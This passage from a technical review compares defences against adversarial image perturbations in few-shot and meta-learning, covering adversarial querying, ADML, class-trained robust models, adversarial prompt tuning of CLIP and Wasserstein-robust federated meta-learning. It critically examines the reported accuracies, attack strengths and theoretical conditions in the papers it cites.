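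One result in these checks is inconsistent: on CIFAR-FS, R2-D2's accuracy was higher under the attack with 20 starting points (46.6%) than under the attack with one (44.8%). Extra starts can't raise accuracy if the model and images stay the same, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

*Long-term Cross Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) provides an outside check by reporting a separate run of adversarial querying on ProtoNet. On one-shot tasks, robust accuracy was 19.9% after 10 PGD steps and 19.8% after 100. More PGD steps would probably not change robust accuracy much, though a different kind of attack still could.

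### ADML under the stronger attack

Goldblum and colleagues reimplemented ADML and ran the same test on it. Its five-shot robust accuracy on miniImageNet was 18.5%, whereas Yin and colleagues had reported 57.0% on perturbed images after clean adaptation. Yin and colleagues had used a weaker attack, which can make a defence look more robust than it is.

The attack may not account for the whole difference, because the reimplemented model reached only 47.8% on clean images, 12 points less than the original. But the drop in accuracy caused by the perturbations also grew, from 2.4 points to 29.3.

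ADML is not worthless either. It still did far better than undefended MAML's 0.03%. And the main results table in the adversarial querying paper compares it with R2-D2, which has a better way of adapting. When both methods train a MAML model, the contest is closer:

| Training of a 5-shot MAML model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.3 | 0.03 |
| ADML | 47.8 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial querying | 33.5 | 23.1 |

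Adversarial querying has 4.6 points higher robust accuracy than ADML here, but 14.3 points lower clean accuracy. The better choice depends on how often the user expects an attack. On Omniglot, the two methods have similar robust accuracy, at 94.2% for ADML and 95.9% for adversarial querying.

ADML's use of FGSM in training may not explain its poor results, since Wang and colleagues found that training with one-step attacks can work well. They trained MAML with single steps from random starting points and tested it with ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 23.0%, about the same as the 22.9% they got from training with ten-step PGD. Using a one-step attack in training can therefore be a sensible way to save computation, provided that the test uses a strong attack.

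### Defending only at adaptation time

Adversarial querying takes a lot of compute, so it would help if users could add robustness to an ordinary initialisation later. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by running adversarial training during adaptation, with seven PGD steps on the support images.

On five-shot miniImageNet tasks, MAML's robust accuracy rose from 0.03% to 1.55%, while its clean accuracy fell from 60.3% to 32.5%. At one shot, robust accuracy reached 0.20%. The robust accuracy gain was larger on Omniglot, from 82.3% to 87.9% at five shots, but MAML was already fairly robust there.

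Ten gradient steps on 25 images are apparently too few to rebuild the features of a network that has never been trained on adversarial examples. Once meta-training has produced robust features, adversarial adaptation is unnecessary. It raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially queried MAML model only from 23.1% to 23.3%. Wang and colleagues found a similarly small gain in their one-shot experiments, from 22.9% to 23.5%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The robustness in these models comes almost entirely from the initialisation, and adaptation on a few clean images does not destroy it.

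Another option is to clean each query image before classifying it. Goldblum and colleagues tested two such filters on an ordinary R2-D2 model. DefenseGAN replaces the query with the closest image a generator can produce, and the superresolution defence removes noise and then sharpens the result. Both cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-FS from 82.8% to 35.2%. Robust accuracy was 28.1% with DefenseGAN and 23.0% with superresolution. Adversarial querying achieved 69.3% clean accuracy and 44.8% robust accuracy on the same tasks. The filters performed worse even though their networks had trained on all the CIFAR-100 classes, including the test classes, which would not be possible in real few-shot use.

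### Perturbing the support images as well

One reason to leave the support set clean is that doing so takes less computation, so Goldblum and colleagues tested whether perturbing it as well would help. They trained MAML with perturbed images in both loops and then attacked the queries as before.

| MiniImageNet, MAML | 5-shot: clean | Robust | 1-shot: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed queries only | 33.5 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 17.9 |
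| Perturbed queries and support | 30.0 | 22.6 | 22.4 | 19.1 |

There is no gain at five shots. At one shot both accuracies improve by about a point, but the robust figure stays below 20%.

Training with perturbed support images can also make a model depend on perturbed images when it adapts. On five-shot Omniglot tasks, such a model had 95.7% robust accuracy when it adapted on perturbed images, but 77.7% when it adapted on clean ones. Goldblum and colleagues describe this "massive loss" as a general problem, but on miniImageNet robust accuracy fell only from 23.0% to 22.6%.

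Wang and colleagues support the main conclusion with a different training objective. They kept the ordinary query loss and added a penalty for the loss on perturbed queries. Adding adversarial training to the inner loop as well made almost no difference to robust accuracy at any test perturbation limit up to 10/255.

### Adapting only the last layer

R2-D2 and MetaOptNet freeze the feature extractor during adaptation, and both beat MAML. To test whether freezing matters, Goldblum and colleagues trained MAML with adversarial querying but let the inner loop update only the last layer. On five-shot miniImageNet tasks, clean accuracy rose from 33.5% to 40.1%, and robust accuracy from 23.1% to 25.2%.

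Their explanation draws on earlier work on transfer learning, which found that retraining the early layers of a robust network damages its robustness. If adaptation on clean images changes those layers, it can undo some of the robustness gained from adversarial querying. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. Full MAML has low clean accuracy here, and restricting the inner loop may just make it easier to train. Clean accuracy rose three times as much as robust accuracy, and robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, which would be surprising if the main benefit were more robust features.

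Wang and colleagues got a different result. The next table shows their experiments on one-shot miniImageNet tasks, with perturbations limited to 2/255 in both training and the ten-step PGD test. The penalty rows are for models trained on the objective with both clean and perturbed queries.

| Training | Clean | Robust | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAML | 43.6 | 3.2 | 42 |
| Adversarial querying | 29.6 | 24.9 | 52 |
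| Penalty on perturbed queries | 40.9 | 22.9 | 54 |
| Penalty, last layer only | 37.5 | 22.7 | 36 |
| Penalty, one-step attack in training | 40.8 | 23.0 | 44 |

Adapting only the last layer lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points, left robust accuracy nearly unchanged and cut training time by a third. The two studies differ in the number of examples per class, the size of the perturbations and the training objective, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Freezing the feature extractor looks like a good way to save computation, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain.

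### The price in accuracy and computing time

The same table shows that much of the accuracy lost to adversarial querying is avoidable. Adversarial querying discards the clean query loss altogether. Wang and colleagues keep it and minimise

L(φ, Q) + γ · max over perturbations of L(φ, Q_adv),

with γ = 0.2. This gives up two points of robust accuracy and recovers 11 points of clean accuracy. In a further variant they added a contrastive loss, which draws together the features of different versions of the same image, and reached 38.6% clean and 26.8% robust. That beats adversarial querying on both measures.

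Goldblum and colleagues had less success with TRADES, a loss that penalises a model when its predictions for an image and its perturbed copy differ. With R2-D2 on five-shot miniImageNet tasks, the best setting raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points, and a heavier penalty lowered both.

Goldblum and colleagues estimate that an n-step attack multiplies the number of gradient steps in training by n + 1. The measured increase in computing time is smaller and varies a great deal between learners. The researchers trained for 60 epochs on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, and total training time can be calculated from the hours per epoch given in the appendix.

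| Learner | Hours per epoch: ordinary | With adversarial querying | Increase | Total for 60 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 0.047 | 0.065 | 1.4 times | 4 hours |
| R2-D2 | 0.067 | 0.182 | 2.7 times | 11 hours |
| MetaOptNet | 0.326 | 1.543 | 4.7 times | 93 hours |

For MAML, the training times reported by Wang and colleagues imply an increase of only a quarter. One likely reason is that MAML already spends most of its time differentiating through the inner loop, which the query attack doesn't repeat. In all cases, the developer spends the extra time once, during meta-training, and users can adapt the finished model on clean images without any extra computation.

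Liu and colleagues tried to reduce training time by alternating five epochs of clean training with five epochs of adversarial querying. They also added a module that removes noise from the features. ProtoNet's training time fell from 8.4 hours to 6.6, and on five-shot miniImageNet tasks its clean accuracy rose from 39.9% to 44.8% and its robust accuracy from 26.0% to 27.9%. MetaOptNet took slightly longer to train, 9.6 hours instead of 9.4. Its headline gains of 9.7 points in clean accuracy and 2.88 in robust accuracy come from two differently trained models, each compared with adversarial querying plus TRADES. Compared with plain adversarial querying, a single model gained 2.4 points in clean accuracy and 2.2 in robust accuracy.

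Liu and colleagues also trained R2-D2 with adversarial querying and reached 35.1% clean and 23.9% robust accuracy, while Goldblum and colleagues had reported 57.9% and 31.5%. This raises a question about how well the original results replicate, although Liu and colleagues used a different optimiser and ten fewer epochs. The gap between the two runs is larger than most of the improvements from later variants.

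Later papers vary this approach. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) builds MAML's training tasks from adversarial examples so that a radio-signal classifier can adjust to a new attack from a few samples of it. *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (2022) drops task sampling, and *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) tunes the prompts of a vision-language model.

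### What these defences do for a poisoned support set

The adversarial querying results do not measure support attacks. Even the variant trained with perturbed support images was tested only on perturbed queries. Its training perturbations also made the support images themselves hard to classify, which is not MetaAttacker's goal.

Adversarial querying might still give some protection. It favours features that change little when pixels change, so in a learner with a frozen feature extractor, the features of an altered support image should stay closer to those of the original. The argument is weaker for MAML, because the training objective does not directly penalise the mixed derivative that the damage depends on.

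Oldewage and colleagues list the ADML study as work on query attacks, but many of its tests are closer to support attacks. In these tests, the model adapts on perturbed images and then classifies clean ones, which resembles the swap attack of Oldewage and colleagues. When Yin and colleagues perturbed ten of the 25 images in a five-shot support set, ADML's accuracy on clean queries fell from 59.4% to 58.1%.

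Undefended MAML's accuracy also fell only slightly in that test, from 61.5% to 56.7%. When Xu and colleagues also altered ten of 25 images, on a similar network with the same number of adaptation steps, MetaAttacker lowered MAML's accuracy by 44 points. They may have allowed larger pixel changes, and they chose which images to alter, but the gap still suggests that the FGSM images were a poor substitute for a real support attack. Finding out whether ADML or adversarial querying helps against such an attack would require running MetaAttacker on initialisations from both methods, with the same pixel limit and number of adaptation steps as for ordinary MAML.

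## Whether robust few-shot models need meta-learning

Adversarial querying builds the attack into meta-training, so a developer has to sample tasks, adapt the model to each one and then attack the adapted model. A simpler method is to train one ordinary classifier on perturbed images from all the training classes, freeze its feature extractor and fit a new last layer to each support set. If this works as well, robustness to query attacks does not have to be meta-learned.

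### The case for training on tasks

Goldblum and colleagues tested both methods with four learners on five-shot miniImageNet tasks. For each learner, robust accuracy was five to six percentage points higher with adversarial querying than with the other method.

Wang and colleagues, whose version of MAML adds a penalty for the loss on perturbed queries, made a similar comparison on one-shot tasks, with a four-layer network and perturbations of 2/255. Ordinary adversarial training on the whole training set gave 28.2% clean and 19.0% robust accuracy, while adversarial querying gave 29.6% and 24.9%.

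Their ordinary classifier may have been a weak baseline, though. Without any adversarial training, it reached only 29.7% clean accuracy, almost 14 points below MAML. *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* cites earlier work in which ordinary pretraining matched or beat meta-learning on clean images. The baseline was therefore probably poorly trained or poorly adapted, which would lower its robust accuracy too.

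Other results from Wang and colleagues fit the simpler recipe fairly well. They had found that adversarial training is needed only in the outer loop. To explain why, they picked a random neuron from the layer that feeds the classifier and searched for the change to an input image that would activate it most. In the robust models, these changes followed the outlines and colours of objects, whereas in ordinary MAML they had no such structure. The robust model's patterns looked almost the same after it adapted to clean images, so its robustness seems to lie in features that adaptation leaves mostly intact. Another way of training those features might then work just as well.

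### Unlabelled images and a contrastive loss

Wang and colleagues also tried to improve the features with unlabelled data. They first added the TRADES penalty on changed predictions. Because this penalty ignores the true label, they could apply it to extra unlabelled images, equal in number to those in miniImageNet. Their second addition combines TRADES with the contrastive loss, which treats cropped, rotated and adversarially perturbed copies as versions of the same image and pushes apart the features of different images.

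The table gives percentage accuracy against ten-step PGD. The perturbation limit is 2/255 on miniImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-FS, so results on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

| Training of MAML | miniImageNet 1-shot, four layers: clean | Robust | miniImageNet 1-shot, ResNet-18: clean | Robust | CIFAR-FS 5-shot: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.6 | 3.2 | 43.1 | 5.3 | 67.2 | 0.2 |
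| Adversarial querying | 29.6 | 24.9 | 30.0 | 20.1 | 52.3 | 34.0 |
| Penalty on perturbed queries | 40.8 | 23.0 | 38.9 | 19.9 | 57.2 | 32.6 |
| TRADES with unlabelled images | 37.1 | 25.5 | 41.9 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 34.8 |
| TRADES with contrastive loss | 38.6 | 26.8 | 44.0 | 21.5 | 58.0 | 35.3 |

TRADES without the unlabelled images gave 39.1% clean and 23.6% robust accuracy in the first setting, so adding the images raised robust accuracy by two points and lowered clean accuracy by two points. On five-shot CIFAR-FS tasks they made almost no difference. The contrastive loss has the best robust accuracy in every column, half a point to 1.3 points above the variant with unlabelled images.

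Wang and colleagues did not report training times for the last two variants, which need more computation than the simple penalty because they process extra images or extra copies.

The larger ResNet-18 has lower robust accuracy than the four-layer network under all four defences, although larger networks usually gain more from ordinary adversarial training. *A Simple Approach* also reports difficulty scaling up meta-learning with PGD training, which is one reason to look for an alternative.

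### Training one classifier without sampling tasks

The method in that paper starts with standard seven-step PGD adversarial training on the training classes. It keeps a running average of the feature extractor's weights and then freezes them. For a new class with one example, it averages the example's features with the centres of the two most similar training classes, so that an unusual photograph has less influence. It assigns each query to the class with the nearest average. The user never has to generate an adversarial image, and the paper reports higher robust accuracy than the meta-learned defences in most settings.

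Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*, also train a single classifier on all the training classes. At test time they discard its last layer and compare each query with class averages, as ProtoNet does. They add three components to plain adversarial training:

- An auxiliary classifier looks at the features and predicts whether they came from a clean or a perturbed image.
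- A weighting scheme gives more influence to images on which the attack did the most damage.
- A small extra network, the purifier, learns to turn the features of a perturbed image back into those of the clean one.

An attack that ignored the purifier might have failed for that reason alone, making the model seem more robust than it was. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the attacker compute gradients through the purifier.

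*Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 2022 figures and added results for AutoAttack, a standard test that runs four different attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The next table gives percentage accuracy on miniImageNet for models with the same ResNet-12 design and a perturbation limit of 8/255. PGD takes 20 steps. RESISTANCE is the 2024 paper's new method.

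| Method | 1-shot: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | 5-shot: clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 41.9 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 64.5 | 30.8 | 25.7 |
| Robust MAML (Wang and colleagues) | 37.5 | 27.5 | 24.1 | 62.8 | 45.8 | 36.1 |
| Plain adversarial training | 40.6 | 29.1 | – | 60.7 | 47.4 | – |
| The same with three additions | 45.8 | 35.2 | 32.6 | 64.6 | 50.7 | 47.6 |
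| RESISTANCE | 50.3 | 36.1 | 33.7 | 68.8 | 53.8 | 50.5 |

The third row matters most for the dispute because its method has no new components. Plain adversarial training beats adversarial querying by 17 points of robust accuracy at five shots, though its clean accuracy is four points lower. It also narrowly beats robust MAML. It uses one trained model for both one-shot and five-shot tasks, whereas the meta-learned methods train a separate model for each.

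### Why the studies disagree

Goldblum and colleagues found that the simpler recipe scores five or six points lower than meta-learning, while Dong and colleagues found that it scores 17 points higher. Both used 20-step PGD at 8/255. Dong and colleagues also say their ResNet-12 is the same network that earlier studies used, including Goldblum and colleagues' study.

The two groups' results for adversarial querying roughly agree. With MetaOptNet, the learner that uses the larger network, Goldblum and colleagues measured 28.1% robust accuracy at five shots, close to the 30.8% in the table. Their results for the simpler recipe differ much more, with Goldblum and colleagues getting 22.5% and Dong and colleagues 47.4%. One group fitted a support vector machine as the last layer and the other used class averages, and training length and learning rate may also have differed. Neither paper isolates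 the cause, but the simpler recipe should not be judged by the lower result, since it can reach 47%.

The figures for robust MAML need more caution. Wang and colleagues reported 19.9% to 21.5% robust accuracy on one-shot miniImageNet tasks, using ResNet-18 and a perturbation limit of 2/255. In the table, their method scores 27.5% with the smaller ResNet-12 at 8/255. The two models must have been trained quite differently, so we can learn little from this row about the models that Wang and colleagues built.

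The five-shot PGD accuracy reported for robust MAML is also too high. Dong and colleagues report 44.8% against one-step FGSM and 45.8% against 20-step PGD, although PGD is the stronger attack and should lower accuracy at least as much. Under AutoAttack, accuracy falls to 36.1%. The class-trained model with three additions scores only three points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so its lead over robust MAML grows from five points to more than 11.

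On CIFAR-FS, the ranking of the two meta-learned methods reverses. Five-shot accuracy under AutoAttack is 41.6% for adversarial querying and 27.8% for robust MAML, compared with 50.9% for the 2022 method and 58.8% for RESISTANCE. The class-trained model is more accurate than both meta-learned methods on each benchmark.

The 2022 method also kept more of its robustness on unfamiliar images. After training on CIFAR-FS, adversarial querying had 56.9% clean accuracy on five-shot miniImageNet tasks but only 14.2% under AutoAttack, less than a constant answer would get. The 2022 method had 50.7% and 30.2%. Dong and colleagues suggest that training on thousands of tasks from the same few classes overfits the model to those classes.

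It remains odd that the class-trained model loses accuracy so slowly as perturbations grow. When the perturbation limit doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, its five-shot accuracy under PGD fell only from 50.7% to 42.4%, while that of adversarial querying fell from 30.8% to 8.1%. Its accuracy declined similarly slowly under AutoAttack up to 12/255, so a weak attack is a less likely explanation. Since the two papers share a first author and most of their baseline figures, a rerun by another group would still be useful.

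### Both kinds of training on one network

The 2024 paper contains a fairer test. It compares training on tasks, which it calls *similarity learning* because the model learns to match queries with class averages, with ordinary classification, which it calls *class concept learning*. Both methods minimise the loss on clean images plus a penalty for predictions that change when the images are perturbed. The table compares them on CIFAR-FS, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

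| Network | Training | 1-shot: clean | Robust | 5-shot: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Tasks | 50.0 | 30.9 | 68.6 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Classes | 47.4 | 32.2 | 66.2 | 48.8 |
| ResNet-34 | Tasks | 52.2 | 34.0 | 72.4 | 49.9 |
| ResNet-34 | Classes | 50.1 | 36.7 | 69.9 | 53.6 |

Training on classes gives one to four points more robust accuracy and two to three points less clean accuracy. These differences are much smaller than the 17-point gap between plain adversarial training and adversarial querying on miniImageNet, so most of that gap probably comes from other parts of the training recipe, such as the loss.

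RESISTANCE trains one learner of each kind side by side, on networks of the same design. After each training step it updates a third, shared set of parameters:

θ_shared ← βθ_shared + (1 − β)[γθ_tasks + (1 − γ)θ_classes].

With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, the shared parameters move 1% of the way towards the average of the two learners at each step. From epoch 40 onwards, the method copies the shared parameters back into both learners every ten steps, which keeps the learners close enough for their average to be useful. It also slows whichever learner is currently more robust and starts the attacks on both from a common perturbation for each class. At test time, the method uses only the shared network.

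Pairing a learner trained on tasks with one trained on classes worked much better than pairing two of the same kind. On five-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, the mixed pair had 58.8% robust accuracy, compared with 51.2% for two class-trained learners and 46.3% for two task-trained learners. The mixed pair also had the highest clean accuracy, 74.8%, and beat a single ResNet-34, which has almost twice as many parameters as the pair's two ResNet-12 networks combined. Dong and colleagues attribute the mixed pair's advantage to the learners' different class boundaries. In their tests, the task-trained learner held up better against small perturbations and the class-trained one against large perturbations.

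Training on tasks thus seems useful but not necessary, and it takes time. On miniImageNet, robust MAML took 15.6 hours to train, the 2022 method took 10.7 and RESISTANCE took 16.9. When trained with a one-step attack, RESISTANCE took 5.3 hours and still reached five-shot accuracy of 68.4% on clean images and 50.4% under AutoAttack.

### Tuning the prompts of a vision-language model

Many few-shot systems now start from a large pretrained model such as CLIP, which compares an image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *Prompt tuning* replaces the words around the class name with vectors learned from a few examples. Adversarial prompt tuning learns these vectors from perturbed examples, without the sampled tasks or the inner and outer loops of meta-learning.

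*Learning What Not to Learn*, a November 2026 conference paper, introduces a method of this kind called ADAPT. It responds to a problem the researchers noticed in earlier methods, where the loss on perturbed images stayed stable for the classes used in tuning but rose for other classes as training went on. They suspected that the prompts were learning shortcuts, features that resist the attack on the training classes but mean little for other classes.

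ADAPT therefore trains *decoy* prompts alongside the target prompt. The decoys learn to classify perturbed images while moving away from the meaning of the handwritten prompt, which encourages them to pick up the shortcuts. The target prompt learns from the same images but must stay close to the handwritten prompt and at right angles to the decoys. The user discards the decoys after training. A second version, ADAPT_M, also adds learnable vectors to the image encoder.

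The experiments cover 11 datasets, from pets and cars to satellite photographs, and use 100-step PGD at 4/255. The combined score is the harmonic mean of clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r,

H = 2cr/(c + r),

which stays close to the lower of the two. The table gives averages for ADAPT_M. The approximate robust figures follow from the other two columns.

| Examples per class | Clean | Robust | Combined score |
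|---|---|---|---|
| None (handwritten prompt) | 33.7 | 10.8 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 38.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 45.1 | about 17 | 24.8 |
| 16 | about 51 | about 21 | 30.1 |

The rise from 20.0% to 30.1% thus corresponds to gains of about 13 points in clean accuracy and eight in robust accuracy. The score depends mainly on robust accuracy. At one example per class, an extra point of robust accuracy raises the score about eight times as much as an extra point of clean accuracy. Even with 16 examples, the model misclassifies nearly four in five perturbed images.

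More examples account for most of the improvement. An earlier adversarial prompt-tuning method, APT, rises from 17.4% to 29.0% over the same range, so at 16 examples ADAPT_M is only about one point ahead. These figures cannot be compared with the five-way results above, because the perturbation limit is half as large and some datasets have far more classes, such as ImageNet with 1,000.

ADAPT's advantage is clearer on classes not used for tuning. In a separate test, the researchers tuned on 16 examples of each class in half of a dataset's classes, then tested on the other half using only the class names. The untuned model had 16.1% robust accuracy on these new classes. APT reduced this to 11.0%, ADAPT lowered it only slightly to 15.7%, and ADAPT_M raised it to 17.8%. On the classes used for tuning, all three roughly doubled the untuned model's robust accuracy of 14.6%.

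All of these models start from an adversarially trained version of CLIP, and the choice of version greatly affects robustness. A larger adversarially trained CLIP model reached 40.0% robust accuracy on the new classes before any tuning, and no choice of prompt on the smaller model came close. Tuning the larger model then raised robust accuracy from 35.5% to 61.2% on the classes used for tuning, but slightly lowered it on the new ones. This supports the view that most of the robustness comes from the feature extractor, although a few perturbed examples can add a lot for the classes they come from. The comparison does not show how much of that gain clean examples would have produced.

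### What this means for the initialisation

Meta-learning does not seem to cause the weakness to query attacks, because an undefended network with ordinary training was about as weak. Wang and colleagues ran the same attack on their four-layer network after each kind of training, and robust accuracy was 3.2% for ordinary MAML and 3.5% for the ordinary classifier. Both were practically defenceless, although the classifier lost a smaller share of its accuracy because its clean accuracy was lower.

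Adversarial training makes features more robust with or without task sampling, and methods that don't sample tasks now have some of the best results. These results also suggest that networks never trained on perturbed images are vulnerable to perturbed queries, including meta-learned initialisations. The studies leave the support set clean, so this conclusion does not extend to poisoned support examples. Certified methods, such as the one in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, address those.

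Meta-learning may still have an advantage when the whole network has to adapt. The class-trained methods keep their extractors frozen. *A Simple Approach* reports better results with a frozen extractor and warns that further training on clean images could erase the robustness. When Goldblum and colleagues let MAML's inner loop update a class-trained network, its robust accuracy was 18.0%, compared with 23.1% after adversarial querying. But their class-trained extractors were weak, and none of the later papers repeats this test with a better one.

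## Wasserstein-robust federated meta-learning

Clients in federated learning can train one ordinary classifier together instead of meta-learning an initialisation. Lin and colleagues compared such a classifier with a federated version of MAML on synthetic data, handwritten digits and Twitter messages. The meta-learned initialisation adapted better to new clients in all three cases, and its advantage was larger when the new client had less data. The ordinary shared model tended to overfit when fine-tuned on a few examples.

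They then added Robust FedML, a defence against perturbed inputs, which they describe as the first use of DRO to make meta-learning robust. Like adversarial querying, it adapts on clean support data and trains against perturbed query data. The main difference is that adversarial querying limits how much each image can change, whereas Robust FedML limits the average change over a client's data.

### What each client minimises

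Client i first adapts with one gradient step on its clean support set, which gives the parameters φᵢ. Together the clients then solve

min over θ of Σᵢ wᵢ { L(φᵢ, Qᵢ) + max over P in 𝒰ᵢ of E_P[ℓ(φᵢ, x, y)] },

where wᵢ is the client's share of all the data. The first term in the braces is the adapted model's loss on clean query data. The second is its worst expected loss over the distributions in 𝒰ᵢ, which all lie near the client's own distribution Pᵢ.

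The set 𝒰ᵢ is a Wasserstein ball containing every distribution P with W(P, Pᵢ) ≤ ρ. Here W(P, Pᵢ) is the smallest average squared Euclidean distance ‖x − x₀‖² between original inputs x₀ and moved inputs x, over all ways of turning Pᵢ into P without changing labels. If no such way exists, W(P, Pᵢ) is infinite.

Keeping the clean loss in the objective is sensible, since Wang and colleagues recovered 11 points of clean accuracy that way in their version of adversarial querying. The opponent acts separately inside each client and cannot shift weight between clients, so the objective does not prioritise the client with the highest loss, and it assumes all clients report honestly.

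### From distributions to shifted inputs

Searching over every distribution in a ball is an infinite-dimensional problem. Lin and colleagues simplify it with a method from Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, which replaces the limit ρ with a price λ. The opponent may now choose any distribution but pays λ for each unit of transport cost:

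max over P of { E_P[ℓ(φᵢ, x, y)] − λW(P, Pᵢ) }.

A hard limit links the examples, because an opponent who moves one image a long way has less left for the others. A fixed price removes that link. The opponent should move an image whenever the gain in loss exceeds the price of the move, whatever happens to the other images. The expression above therefore equals

the average over examples (x₀, y) from Pᵢ of max over x of { ℓ(φᵢ, x, y) − λ‖x − x₀‖² }.

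This *dual* form replaces the search for a worst-case distribution with a search for one shifted input per example. Pᵢ is not known exactly, so the client averages over its own examples.

Suppose that inputs are single numbers and the loss is ax. The opponent maximises ax − λ(x − x₀)², whose derivative is a − 2λ(x − x₀). Setting this to zero gives the worst input,

x = x₀ + a/(2λ).

With a = 1, the shift grows from 0.05 at λ = 10 to 0.5 at λ = 1 and 5 at λ = 0.1, so a smaller λ makes the adversary stronger.

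The shift also grows with the slope a. At λ = 1, an example with a slope of 3 moves by 1.5, and one with a slope of 0 does not move. The opponent therefore makes the largest shifts to the inputs the model is most sensitive to, which it could not do if every input had the same limit.

### Why a fixed price is not a fixed radius

Sinha and colleagues also give a dual for the original problem with the hard limit. The worst expected loss within the ball equals

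min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + the average penalised maximum }.

In the linear example, the penalised maximum is ax₀ + a²/(4λ), so the best λ minimises λρ + a²/(4λ), which gives λ = a/(2√ρ). For a = 1 and ρ = 0.25, λ is 1 and the shift is 0.5, the largest the limit allows.

The best λ depends on the slope a, which changes as the model trains. If training reduces a from 1 to 0.1, λ must also fall from 1 to 0.1 to keep the same radius. If λ stays at 1, the shift shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, so the opponent gets weaker as the model becomes more robust. Bai and colleagues make the general point that a fixed λ may be right for some radius, but that radius may be far from the one the developer wants.

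The dual can also certify a trained model, because for any λ the expression in braces is an upper bound on the worst expected loss in the ball. Sinha and colleagues computed such certificates for a small synthetic problem and for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. On the synthetic problem, the certificate was almost tight near the level of robustness the model had reached in training. These certificates bound the loss, not the error rate, and are valid only if the opponent's maximisation over x finds the true maximum.

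When λ is large, the penalty curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards, so the penalised loss has a single peak and gradient ascent will find it easily. When λ is small, there may be several peaks. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, which have kinks, and recommend smooth activations instead.

They tested a small, smooth convolutional network on MNIST. With λ at about 0.37, the penalised loss was strongly concave, and so had a single peak, for 98% of the training images. When they halved λ, this failed for more than 10% of the images. They write that the method then becomes a heuristic like its rivals, and it did worse than those rivals against large perturbations. Protection against strong attacks needs a smaller λ than the guarantee allows.

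The cost was similar to that of other adversarial training, at five to ten times the time for ordinary training.

### The training algorithm

Robust FedML repeats the following steps:

1. Each client adapts the current initialisation with one gradient step on its clean support set.
2. The client updates its copy of the initialisation to reduce the adapted model's loss on clean query data plus its loss on a stored set of adversarial examples. The stored set starts empty.
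3. After T₀ of these local updates, the server averages the clients' parameters, weighted by dataset size, and sends the result back.
4. After every N₀ rounds of averaging, each client draws some examples from its query and adversarial sets. It shifts each input by gradient ascent on the penalised loss and adds the result, with its label unchanged, to the adversarial set.

Each client generates adversarial examples at most R times, because some devices have little computing power. In their MNIST experiment, Lin and colleagues set T₀ = 5, N₀ = 7 and R = 2. The clients therefore generated adversarial examples after 35 local updates and again after 70, then reused them for the rest of training.

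Sinha and colleagues instead compute a new perturbation each time they draw an example. Perturbations made for an early model may have little effect on a later one. This may not matter much for a linear classifier, because its gradient always lies in the space spanned by a few weight vectors. A deep network's gradients can change more, so reusing old perturbations would be riskier.

The gradient ascent raises a more immediate problem. Lin and colleagues used ten steps of size 1. In the linear example, if d is the current shift, one such step changes it to

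d + a − 2λd = (1 − 2λ)d + a.

The table compares the exact worst shift for a = 1 with the result of ten steps that start at d = 0.

| λ | Exact worst shift | Shift after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | about −300 billion |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.46 |

At λ = 10, each step overshoots the peak by 19 times the previous error, so the search diverges. At λ = 1, it alternates between 0 and 1 and is back at the original input after ten steps. The search gets close to the peak only at λ = 0.1.

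The experiment used logistic regression, whose curved loss would slightly dampen the oscillation at λ = 1. The curvature would not prevent the divergence at λ = 10, because the gradient of the loss is bounded while the penalty's gradient keeps growing. Inputs that large would have ruined the training, but Lin and colleagues report no such failure. Their code may have clipped the pixel values or used smaller steps, although the paper mentions neither.

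### What the theorem requires

Lin and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which the penalised objective has exactly one minimiser. It does not show that the algorithm above reaches that minimiser, or how quickly, although they present Robust FedML as an algorithm with guaranteed convergence.

They do prove such a result for the version without the defence. In that version, the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value shrinks geometrically to a floor. The floor is higher when the clients differ more or make more local updates between rounds of averaging, and it disappears if they average after every update.

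The theorem for the robust version assumes that the loss on each example is *strongly convex* in the parameters, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ > 0 in every direction. It also assumes smooth derivatives and bounded gradients. Let H be an upper limit on the curvature, B on the size of the gradient, and κ on how fast the second derivatives change. The learning rate of the inner step must then satisfy

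α ≤ min{ μ/(2μH + κB), 1/μ },

and the price must satisfy

λ ≥ H_xx + H_θx H_xθ/μ.

Here H_xx bounds how fast the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes as the input moves. The other two constants bound the mixed derivative of the loss, which also determines how much influence a poisoned support image has.

Lin and colleagues never report these constants, so they do not show that λ = 0.1, their most robust setting, meets the condition. Their description of the model suggests that it does not. Each client holds about 34 images of 784 pixels. These images span at most 34 directions in pixel space, so the weights can change in many ways without altering any prediction on them. The loss is flat along those changes, so μ is zero. The theorem then requires an infinite λ and a learning rate of zero, which rules out all three settings they tried.

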